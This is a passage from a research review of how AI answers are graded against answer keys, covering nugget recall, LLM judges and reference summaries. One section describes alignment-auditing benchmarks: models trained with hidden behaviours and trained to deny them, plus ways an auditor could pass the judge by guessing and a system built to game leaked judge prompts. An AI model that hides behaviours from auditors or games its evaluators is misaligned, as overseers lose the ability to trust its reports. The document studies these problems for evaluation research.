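The automatic method is much less reliable on individual questions. The average τ within one question was 0.490 against the edited nuggets, so about three quarters of pairs of answers were in the same order, where chance would give half. Errors on single questions largely cancel out in a system's average. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method can rank systems but is inadequate for finding what went wrong with a particular answer.

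Much of the disagreement seems to come from the nuggets themselves. When GPT-4o did only the matching, using the edited nuggets, the average τ within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Some of that rise was inevitable because the human assessors and the model were now using the same list, but the result still supports having people work on the nuggets and a model do the matching. This is also a sensible use of people's time, since a finished list can be used to grade any number of answers. Writing nuggets from scratch took an assessor about 2.5 hours per question, and editing a draft took about one hour.

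GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, 18.7% of its labels were "partly supported", compared with 6.6% of the assessors' labels, and it agreed with only about two thirds of their "supported" labels. This lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking if GPT-4o is equally strict with every system. It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o's errors, because only one assessor labelled each question and two assessors would also have disagreed sometimes.

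According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the 2025 track again used strict vital recall, but with several models instead of GPT-4o alone. In one setting, NIST's assessors edited the nuggets before GPT-4.1 matched them.

Recall over nuggets does not account for anything else in an answer, including false statements. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a track on writing longer reports that addresses this with an F1 score, which combines nugget coverage with how well the cited documents support the report's sentences. A nugget counts only if the report also cites a source for it. Assessors checked 24,399 report sentences for nuggets and found them in only 9,485 (39%). Checking the other sentences against their sources avoids treating them all as errors.

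### Nugget scores and users' votes

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared nugget scores with the votes of ordinary users rather than the judgments of TREC's trained assessors. In each comparison on the website Search Arena, called a battle, a user asks a question, sees answers from two models that can search the web, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad".

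The team used 5,103 single-turn battles. GPT-4.1 wrote about 12.5 nuggets per battle from the two responses and the web pages the models had found, then matched the nuggets to each response. The score counted both vital and okay nuggets, including those a response only partly supported, because the team found Vital Strict too harsh when there were few nuggets. Scores within 0.07 of each other counted as a tie.

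Nugget scores matched the result in 938 of the 1,714 battles that model A had won (54.7%) and 924 of the 1,761 that model B had won (52.5%). There were three possible results, and many of the misses were ties, so these rates are not equivalent to a coin flip. The study also had GPT-4.1 choose between the responses as a holistic judge, with a prompt that listed qualities such as correctness, completeness and depth. The table combines the battles won by either model. Its percentages and the two tie counts are calculated from the study's figures.

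| Result in battles with a winner | Nugget scores | Holistic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same side as the voter | 1,862 (54%) | 2,298 (66%) |
| Opposite side | 817 (24%) | 1,102 (32%) |
| Tie | 796 (23%) | about 75 (2%) |

The holistic judge almost always picked a winner, so it both agreed and disagreed with voters more often than nugget scores did. When each method picked a winner, nugget scores matched the voter's choice 70% of the time and the holistic judge matched it 68% of the time. If every tie were settled by a coin flip, overall agreement would be about 65% for nugget scores and 67% for the holistic judge, so neither method predicts votes clearly better.

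Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues criticise the holistic judge for rarely calling ties. Users voted for a tie or "both bad" in almost a third of battles, while the judge called a tie in only 4.25%. But the nugget scores also missed most ties. The team chose the 0.07 threshold to split battles with a tied vote about evenly between A, B and a tie, so the scores produced a tie in only about a third of them.

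The 54.7% figure is evidence against nugget scoring only if a vote shows which answer has the better facts, and often it doesn't. People also vote for clear writing and good layout, and few will check the sources. When one user's entire query was "Potatoes", one response covered history and nutrition and the other covered cooking and varieties. The user preferred the second response, while the first got the higher nugget score, and neither result was wrong. Zheng and colleagues also found that people often disagree with each other.

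If unclear questions caused much of the disagreement, nugget scores should contradict the vote less often on questions that call for facts. They contradicted it in 15% of battles over knowledge-intensive questions and 19% of those over ambiguous ones, but there were only 196 ambiguous questions, so the difference could be chance. Even on knowledge-intensive questions, nugget scores matched the vote in only 58.8% of A's wins and 55.7% of B's, so many disagreements must have other causes.

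The nuggets in this study also had a serious weakness, because GPT-4.1 wrote them partly from the responses it was about to grade. If a response invents a fact, that fact can become a nugget, and the response then gets credit for containing it. When the team left out the web pages and used only the two responses, the results hardly changed (54.8% and 52.4%). They take this as a sign that the method still works when sources are unavailable. But it also suggests that the score mostly measured which response contained more of the facts found in either one. That probably affects which response people prefer, but measuring it doesn't test the responses against an independent key.

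The study therefore provides little evidence against using nuggets with a good key, or for using them to check accuracy. It does note that nuggets, unlike a holistic verdict, let a developer see which facts a response lacks. However, Pradeep and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this study, had found automatic nuggets too unreliable for diagnosing single answers.

### Checking whether a text contains a fact

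Every nugget score depends on deciding whether a text entails a short statement. One option is to use a small inference model trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is to prompt a general language model to make the decision, as AutoNuggetizer does.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* uses a sample of 80 claims extracted from AI-written answers, 20 by each of four methods. The researchers judged for themselves whether the original text entailed each claim.

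| Checker | Text provided | Conflicts with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Small inference model | the source sentence | 32 of 80 |
| Small inference model | the question, nearby text and source sentence | 12 of 80 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | the question, nearby text and source sentence | 5 of 80 |

The small model rejected too many claims when given only the source sentence. For instance, "it" in the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" refers to the programming language Plankalkül, but this isn't clear from the sentence alone, so the model did not accept a claim that named the language. Adding the nearby text helped, but the input often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers had to cut it. The model also did poorly on claims that combined information from several places. Both problems matter for nuggets, since a 400-word answer can fill most or all of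 that limit.

The comparison shows that the small model misses valid claims. It is much weaker evidence of whether GPT-4o catches invalid ones, because the sample probably contained very few. GPT-4o judged that the source entailed between 89% and 99% of the claims from each extraction method, so a checker that accepted every claim might also have disagreed with the researchers on only about five claims.

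In three of its five mistakes, GPT-4o accepted an invalid claim. One of these claims was that the Curiosity rover belonged to NASA, which is true but wasn't in the text. GPT-4o had filled the gap from its own knowledge. In nugget matching, the same mistake would give a response credit for a fact that it left out. A better test would contain many near misses, such as true statements that aren't in the text.

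Another option is to write the key as exam questions. In *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2024) have a model try to answer each question using only the response. In one version, a program compares the result with a known correct answer. In the other, the model rates from 0 to 5 how well the response answers the question. The second version saves the work of writing correct answers but loses much of the protection of a key. A response claiming that there are nine planets does answer "How many planets are there?", and the model can recognize the error only from its own knowledge.

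### When a model writes the key

A model that writes the nuggets may overlook the same things as the systems it is grading. If GPT-4o tends to leave out a certain kind of fact, an answer key it writes will probably lack that kind of fact too, and a similar system will lose no points for omitting it. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a circular evaluation confuses sounding like a language model with meeting the user's need.

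A key like this is also easier to guess. Dietz, Li and colleagues (*Insider Knowledge*, 2026) modified a nugget-based system called Crucible to produce whatever an LLM judge would score highly. The modified system achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the nuggets or the prompt templates, had leaked or were predictable. AutoNuggetizer's prompts are public, so a competitor could run them on similar documents and write an answer around the resulting nuggets. Deutsch and colleagues' argument for references assumes that the answering system can't produce the reference itself, but in this case it can come close to doing so.

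The high correlations with human assessors only partly address this concern. AutoNuggetizer was new in 2024, so few of the systems in that comparison could have been designed around it. The agreement could weaken as developers optimise for nuggets, and Dietz and colleagues note that some systems already incorporate them.

The obvious remedy is to have people correct the machine's nuggets, as NIST's assessors did for 36 questions. Dietz warns that people who see a model's suggestion first tend to approve it without much thought. NIST's assessors clearly did more than that, since they spent about an hour on each question and turned drafts of 30 nuggets into lists of 14 on average. But striking out bad nuggets is easier than noticing that an important one is missing, so the final list can still lack important nuggets that the model left out. The lower correlation with nuggets written from scratch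 fits this, though it doesn't prove it.

Dietz proposes reversing the order. An expert first reads responses from several anonymous systems in random order, highlights important passages and takes notes. A model then turns the notes into a nugget with consistent wording. For a question about the avocado trade, the expert might note a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", which the model rewrites as a full question about crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the wording and preview which responses would match it. The model matches responses to nuggets but is not allowed to suggest nuggets.

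The expert also labels each nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". An "avoid" nugget is a false or irrelevant statement that lowers a response's score. These nuggets penalize errors that recall alone would miss, at least when someone has anticipated them.

This seems a better division of labour than editing a draft, but the tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no user study. Nobody has shown that it produces better nuggets or how long they take to write. It also doesn't entirely remove shared blind spots, because the expert starts from what the systems wrote. A fact that all of them missed will get on the list only if the expert thinks of it.

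### Key facts and trivia

Another objection is that a plain count gives every fact equal weight. If the question is how many planets the solar system has, a response could describe every planet, never give the number, and still score well. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how often this happens. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions with a paragraph each and then make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong.

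The table shows average scores on questions with a single answer. Precision here is the share of a response's claims supported by trusted documents rather than by the nuggets.

| Score | Normal response | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
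| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |

Most of the difference in recall comes from how many nuggets are counted. These questions had about 12 nuggets on average, of which 3 were vital. Missing a vital nugget therefore lowers recall by about 8 points when all nuggets count and by about 32 when only the vital ones do. Missing facts don't lower precision with either method.

The altered copies weren't always a clean test. Removing the key fact often removed others too, and responses with a missing fact contained about a quarter fewer claims, which explains some of the drop in recall. One copy with a wrong fact calls Geronimo a leader "of the Sioux tribe" but places him among the Chiricahua Apache in the same sentence. A judge looking for the nugget "Geronimo was Apache" could find it there and give full credit. This may be one reason recall fell less for wrong facts than for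 missing ones.

Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging any response with at least one unsupported vital claim. This caught 89.5% of the responses with a wrong key fact, but it also flagged 45.0% of the normal ones. Flagging any response that lacked a vital nugget worked worse. It caught 68.1% of the responses with a missing fact and flagged 54.3% of the normal ones. Some normal responses surely contained real errors, but flags this common are of little use for judging a single answer.

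The remedy for recall dates back to at least 2003, when Voorhees separated "vital" nuggets from "okay" ones. Recall over vital nuggets is essentially TREC's Vital Strict. The criticism applies to All Strict, which Wanner and colleagues used as their baseline, and to the score in the Search Arena study, but much less to TREC's main results.

Importance labels also help less on open-ended questions, such as a request for a biography. On these questions, removing the most important fact lowered recall over vital nuggets from 40.9% to 29.9%, a much smaller drop than on questions with a single answer. It isn't clear, for example, whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation, so a model labels many facts as vital. In the 2024 TREC track, GPT-4o marked 72.5% of its nuggets as vital, and assessors marked about 60% of theirs. When most nuggets are vital, scoring only those changes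 little, which may be why Vital Strict and All Strict agreed about equally well with the human rankings.

Finer weights could better reflect differences in importance between facts, but someone has to choose them. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily down a ranked list and left them out of their main method, because a fact isn't always more important than the one ranked just below it. They leave open how to set better weights, suggesting that it depends on what users want and on the type of question.

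## Scoring auditors who search for a hidden behaviour

The writer of a nugget list can leave out an important fact. Researchers who study alignment auditing (investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviours) can largely avoid this by creating the fact themselves. They train an odd behaviour into a model, ask an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it, and use their own description of the behaviour as the answer key.

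In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of people audited a model, and three found the objective the researchers had planted in it. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies have used AI agents as auditors.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Others are to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, to become much peppier as a conversation goes on, and to invent citations about AI safety.

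Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder method, in which the model imitates answers that don't reveal it, or a harsher one that also penalises confessions. They report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step, and on about 2% after the harsher method.

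The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model, and in most versions of the test it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to at most ten predictions, each with the suspected trigger, the behaviour, quotes from the target and its confidence. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the true description of the hidden behaviour and all the agent's predictions. It writes two or three sentences of explanation, quotes the matching prediction if there is one, and outputs 1 or 0. One match is enough to pass. The prompt allows a pass only if the agent found something that "strongly implies the true quirk", and it rules out vague or general observations.

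| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations where the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

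In the three best tools, a second model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The averages may be slightly high because they appear to include 12 models that the team had used to develop the tools.

The paper doesn't appear to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, which matters because every success rate depends on that judge. There is reason to expect the judge to do fairly well. Comparing short descriptions is much easier than auditing a model, and because PRISM-4 is fictional, the judge has no prior knowledge of it that could conflict with the key, as happened with Lee and colleagues' swapped answers. The judge also rejects many predictions. On one model that opposes AI regulation, the agent with chat alone succeeded in only 1 of 16 audits, so the judge wrongly passed at most one of them. Errors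 are most likely in borderline cases, such as a prediction with the right behaviour but the wrong trigger. Since the judge quotes the prediction it accepts, a person could check a sample of passes quickly.

### Why a vague prediction fails

In the prompt for a related test, Sheshadri and colleagues give "The model is biased" as an example of a bad prediction. It is true of the model that favours Russia and of several others in the set, so a judge that graded predictions only on whether they were true would have to accept it.

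AuditBench requires the prediction to entail the key, so a prediction that would fit almost any model can't pass. If the key is a preference for Russia's interests, predicting that the model is biased fails, because bias doesn't entail that preference, even though the preference entails bias. This check is claim recall with a key that contains one claim.

A strict version of the rule would also reject some good work. Suppose an agent reports that the model criticises the EU's AI law whenever a user mentions it. That is a correct example of opposition to AI regulation, but it doesn't entail opposition to other AI laws. The wording "strongly implies" leaves the judge to decide whether the example is close enough. The agent also has instructions to describe each behaviour as narrowly as possible "to actually get judged correctly", which could make its descriptions narrower than the answer key.

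The two prompts also set slightly different standards. The agent is told to name both the behaviour and its trigger, but the judge's instructions only require a prediction to capture the core pattern "or constraint", so it is unclear whether "gives excessively positive feedback" should pass when the model does this only for Anthropic researchers. Splitting the answer key into a behaviour and a trigger, and having the judge check each, would remove the ambiguity.

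### What ten guesses are worth

The judge reads all the predictions together and ignores the wrong ones. An agent with the list of 14 behaviours, which is now public, could therefore submit any ten without looking at the target model. It would pass on 40 of the 56 models (71%), more than the best tool achieved. Nothing suggests that the agent in the study did this, but a newer model's training data might include the paper. Even an agent without the list could predict flattery and deference to users every time, since chatbots are commonly suspected of both.

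The table shows how much the scoring rule matters by comparing the average scores of two invented auditors under five rules. The investigator submits one prediction for each model and is right half the time. The guesser picks behaviours at random from the list of 14. Where a rule caps the number of predictions, the judge ignores any beyond the cap.

| Scoring rule | Investigator, 1 prediction | Guesser, 3 predictions | Guesser, 10 predictions | Guesser, all 14 |
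|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for any match, no cap | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 point for any match, cap of ten | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 point for any match, cap of three | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 point for any match, minus 0.1 per wrong prediction | 0.45 | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With one true behaviour and *k* predictions, one of them correct, recall is 1 and precision is 1/*k*, so F1 is 2 ÷ (*k* + 1). Ten predictions that include the right one score only 0.18. The deduction of 0.1 penalizes extra predictions less. With it, adding a prediction raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about 9%. Each of the guesser's picks has a 1 in 14 chance, or 7%, so the guesser would do best to submit nothing.

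AuditBench's rule makes sense if a person is going to follow up every prediction, because overlooking a dangerous behaviour is probably worse than checking nine false leads. The cap limits that person's work and applies equally to every tool, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between tools much. But 58.0% is the share of audits in which the right answer was anywhere on the list, even if the agent had little confidence in it. The agent states its confidence in each prediction, so AuditBench could easily also report how often the agent's top choice was right.

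A cap on predictions also doesn't limit the number of claims, because one prediction can contain several. "The model flatters users, promotes itself and always defers to them" is one prediction that covers three of the 14 behaviours. The judge could split such predictions before counting them.

Measuring how much guessing contributes would take little extra work. The same judge could compare each agent's list with the descriptions of the 13 behaviours that its target didn't have. If lists for models without the flattery behaviour often matched "flatters the user", successes on the flattery models would deserve less credit.

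Penalising predictions marked wrong has the same drawback as claim precision, because some of them may be true. Researchers who plant a behaviour can reliably describe what they meant to add, but they don't have a complete list of the model's behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, left in the odd behaviours that Llama already had and accidentally introduced another. In about a fifth of the 11,060 audit transcripts they scanned, the target had written the user's next message as part of its own reply. Faulty training data had caused this, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported the fault would have earned nothing for it under AuditBench's rule and would have lost points under F1.

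### A report with 139 findings

AuditBench followed *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025. One agent in that work investigated the same model as the four human teams. The model had learnt about flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, from invented research papers, and had then learnt to exploit some of those flaws. A single agent solved the problem 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Combining findings differs from submitting every guess because the separate investigations can support or undermine one another before anyone submits an answer.

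Anthropic also released the transcript of an investigation in which the agent's final report lists 139 numbered behaviours. Promoting bottled water appears twice, once in general and once for travel advice. Some entries would fit many chatbots, such as a preference for longer responses, and others aren't behaviours at all, such as "Behavioral complexity indicating sophisticated training contamination".

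The invented papers described 52 flaws, according to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. If each flaw can match only one entry, at least 87 of the list's 139 entries are unmatched, and precision can't exceed about 37%. Recall could still be high, because the list includes many specific habits, such as putting chocolate in savoury recipes.

The same report makes it hard to judge whether the agent found the cause. The agent first concluded that the model had trained on fictional research about reward models, which was close to the truth. It kept looking and then decided that the real cause was invented content across many subjects, with the fictional research as one of four sources. A judge that looks for the true cause anywhere in the report could pass it, while one that compares only the main conclusion with the key could fail it. Both readings are defensible, so the prompt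 needs to specify one.

### Judging how convincing the report is

A holistic judge would read the audit report without the key and rate how convincing or insightful it was. The 139-item report might score well because it is detailed and neatly organised, counts more than 630 fictional citations and presents its explanation as fact.

AuditBench has clearer examples of evidence that would mislead a judge without the answer key. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents spent time on these false leads. A report that quotes a model confessing to a secret goal is dramatic, and a judge without the key has no good way to tell that the confession is false. When scored against the key, agents with the steering tool did much worse than agents with chat alone.

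Near misses are another problem. Agents that audited the increasingly peppy models received summaries describing the growing enthusiasm, but mistook it for sycophancy, an attempt to please the user. A reader who believed this would test for the wrong thing, but the interpretation is sensible, and a well-written report could easily persuade a judge of it.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even when the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training auditors to write convincing reports would make this more likely, because a policy can often become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as Zhou found with arithmetic.

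Still, a judge that only compares predictions with the key gives a lucky guess the same credit as a careful investigation. Rating the evidence separately would help distinguish them. Sheshadri and colleagues don't appear to have scored the same reports with and without the key, so the key's effect on auditing scores is unknown.

A judge that has the answer key can still be asked a less useful question. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the true behaviour and a tool's output, and judged whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the answer. Tools that did well on tests like this often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues mostly attribute this to the agent. For example, it never used the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the audits where that tool was available. Hindsight may also have contributed, since a clue is much easier to recognise when the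 judge already knows the answer.

### Audits without a planted answer

In an audit of a real model, nobody knows whether there is a hidden behaviour to find, and nobody has a description of one to give the judge. AuditBench's agent is told at the start that the target has a planted behaviour, and since every target does, "nothing wrong" is never the correct answer. Anthropic tested auditors more realistically in a blind exercise with three models trained as saboteurs and two harmless ones. Including harmless models lets researchers count false accusations too.

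Even within AuditBench, which used the same 14 behaviours and judge throughout, success didn't carry over well from one way of planting a behaviour to another. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learnt the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but in 22.2% when it had learnt from conversations and received the harsher training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier models, but on the harder ones no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. If a tool's advantage can disappear when researchers plant the same behaviour differently, it may well disappear for behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces that make a model easier to audit.

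*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the general problem. Researchers can't measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI directly, so they study proxies, including models with planted behaviours, and must then judge how relevant the results are. An answer key makes the results on these proxies more reliable but doesn't help researchers judge their relevance.

Real auditors can still test their predictions. If an agent claims that a model praises Anthropic researchers more than other people, someone can send the same essay under different names and affiliations and compare the feedback. Such tests show which predictions are true, so they measure a form of precision without a key. They don't measure recall, which requires knowing what the auditor missed. Another agent from Anthropic's 2025 work found seven of ten planted behaviours, with a person reviewing the many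 suspicious transcripts it produced. The agent then helped to assess the Claude 4 models and found unusual behaviour there too, but nobody knows what share of the total it found.

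## News summaries and other tasks with many acceptable answers

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can write one description that every successful audit must match. But a news article has no single correct summary, because two good summaries can include different facts. If an evaluator uses one of them as the answer key, the judge may mark the other wrong even though everything in it is true.

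*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports how often this happened with FRANK, a public collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as accurate or not. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 summaries, which contained 320 sentences with errors and 312 without. It did this with the summary alone, with the original article, with a human-written reference summary, and with both the article and the reference. A false positive here is a correct sentence that the judge flags as wrong.

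Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of wrong sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences not flagged. A judge that flags every sentence or none scores 0.5. The share of errors found with the reference alone is calculated from the other figures.

| Material given with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
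| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

With nothing to check against, the judge flagged almost every sentence. Giving it the article made it much better, entirely because it flagged fewer correct sentences. Adding the reference then undid about three quarters of the improvement in balanced accuracy, because the judge found roughly 28 more errors but wrongly flagged about 120 more correct sentences.

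These rates are high partly because the judge read each summary three times and the team counted any complaint that came up in at least one run. If the runs had been independent, 31% and 70% would correspond to single-run rates of about 12% and 33%. Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes, so the single-run rates were probably higher, but the reference would have done harm either way.

False positives matter most when somebody acts on them. In another experiment from the same work, models revised their responses after receiving complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The revisions fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the responses had met. When the models were told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The experiment didn't involve summaries, but a model that acted on false complaints about most of its correct sentences would probably make its summaries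 worse too.

### Why true sentences looked like errors

Suppose an article about a ferry fire mentions that the ferry failed a safety inspection in May, but the reference summary leaves this out. A judge that relies on the reference may then mark a true sentence about the inspection as an error, as can happen when claim precision is measured against an incomplete key.

The team believes this explains the false positives, and it very likely explains many of them. But the paper doesn't report whether the flagged sentences were the ones the references left out. Sorting the existing verdicts that way would be a simple test. Some references may also have contained mistakes or details that weren't in the article. The team treats the references as correct and doesn't appear to have checked them.

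Omissions also can't explain why the judge did so badly when it had both texts, because it could have found the failed inspection in the article. The team suspects that the judge compared the summary with the reference because that was easier, since the two are about the same length, while checking an article means first finding the right passage. They didn't test this explanation, but the false positive rate with both texts (70%) was closer to the rate with the reference alone (85%) than to the rate with the article alone (31%).

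That pattern has other possible explanations. The judge might have required support from both texts before accepting a sentence, though the article must have led it to accept some sentences, or the rate would have stayed near 85%. The prompt could also explain the pattern. The team changed only the part that held the extra material, so if the rest said that a summary must agree with that material, the judge was following instructions when it flagged departures from the reference. The prompts are available only on request.

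A better test would make the article as easy to use as the reference. On a different dataset, the team gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false positives. Putting a few such sentences next to the reference would remove most of the need to search the article. If the judge then stopped relying on the reference, the team's explanation would be much more convincing.

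Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar effect in a very different task. Their judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from that record. On the 24 wrong answers whose entries were missing, every judge did worse with the record than without it.

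| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The record caused judges to miss errors, and the reference summary led a judge to find errors that weren't there. In both cases, the judges gave more weight to a short text that didn't mention a point than to a longer one that resolved it. Shah and colleagues say they can't explain why.

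Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for the first three judges, but false alarms returned too. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13. Changing the line from "in force" to a statement that no replacement was recorded didn't help, even though that statement was true. A warning that the reference leaves out true facts might also help a judge of summaries, but someone would have to test it.

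### Questions with one right answer

A reference did much better in the same team's test on 500 question-answering pairs, each with one correct and one made-up answer.

| Material given with the question and answer | Made-up answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Source text | 85.0% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 88.2% | 4.4% | 0.919 |

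Part of the reference's advantage over the source text is mechanical, because the correct answers repeat the reference. These answers account for about three quarters of its lead. The made-up answers are a fairer comparison, and on those the reference led by only 3 points. A simple program that compared each answer with the reference might well have outperformed the judge.

Comparing against the score of 0.645 with neither text also overstates how much the reference helped. When the judge saw the answer alone, it scored 0.790, because it flagged only 20% of the correct answers. The team suspects that seeing the question led the judge to think of its own answer and use that as a key, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain. The reference's gain over 0.790 is 0.129, less than half of the 0.274 that the table suggests.

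Here, adding the reference to the source text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, to about 0.90, only slightly below the accuracy with the reference alone.

The team concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. This is probably right, but the two tests differed in other ways too. The summaries were longer, and the team scored the questions by the majority verdict of the three runs instead of counting every complaint. A more convincing test would keep the questions and rewrite the correct answers as short paragraphs with additional true details. If the judge then flagged those details, the number of acceptable answers would be the likely cause.

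### How much weight the summary result can bear

The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran the test with both texts two more times and got balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627, close to the original 0.618. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the repeats used the same summaries and judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the cheapest of the three judges the team used elsewhere in the paper, and a stronger model might make better use of the article. But it might not, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop of the four judges that Shah and colleagues tested.

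The scoring adds some uncertainty. The judge described errors in its own words, and a small language model matched these descriptions to sentences. No person checked the matches. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rechecked a sample, it accepted about 20 percentage points fewer matches, both with and without the article. Because the drop was similar in both conditions, it shouldn't change the comparison much, but the sample didn't include the runs that used a reference.

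The three authors work at a company, Hosho, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the experiment. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, but readers can't verify this because the predictions were stored in a private repository without an outside timestamp. They also knew some of the results by then. When they predicted that the reference would do worse than the article, they had seen how the judge performed with the article and with nothing. When they predicted that the reference would spoil the benefit of the article, they had seen the results for the reference alone. In their favour, they report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their targets, which one wouldn't expect from a team that hid its failures.

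The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Shi and colleagues. In one of their five tests of judging, eleven judges had to choose the better of two summaries written to specific instructions. A reference raised the judges' agreement with people from 71.0% to 74.5%, even though the prompt told them to discourage content that went beyond the reference, which should encourage the mistake seen with FRANK. Shi and colleagues also found that references help in training on open-ended tasks.

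The two results are compatible because a judge comparing two summaries may penalise both for including true facts that the reference leaves out and still pick the better one. A judge that checks sentences one at a time for errors makes a separate mistake for each of those facts. The people in Shi and colleagues' test were also choosing the better summary overall, so a reference could help by showing what a good summary looks like. Still, the gain on summaries was about half as large as the gains on two of the other tests.

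### Checking truth and checking coverage

The article is better evidence than a reference for deciding whether a summary is true, because the summary has to agree with the article. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested judges with and without the source document, on 1,100 claims from eleven datasets. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it didn't make up for the missing document.

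Giving the judge the source text doesn't always help this much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passages. In translation from English into German and Russian, giving the judge the original sentence made it miss more errors.

The article is also less useful for deciding what a summary should have included. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this problem "omission blindness" and studies it in clinical notes written by AI. It reprints a prompt in actual use that tells the judge not to flag information that is in the conversation but missing from the note, so the judge would have to pass a note that left out a patient's allergy.

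A reference can help the judge assess coverage because it shows what a person thought was important enough to include. It seems sensible to check each sentence of the summary against the article and, in a separate call, check which of the reference's main facts the summary contains. Jafari and colleagues similarly measured recall against a list of facts and precision against search results. With separate calls, the reference can't distract the judge from the article. A summary could still lose credit for including different facts than the reference does, but the judge would no longer report those facts as false.

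### When the examiners disagree

Even the people who write an answer key sometimes disagree about how to apply it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. They had written the questions and the gold answers (model answers that serve as the key) themselves, and each had both, along with the official grading rules, while grading. One essay still received scores of 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

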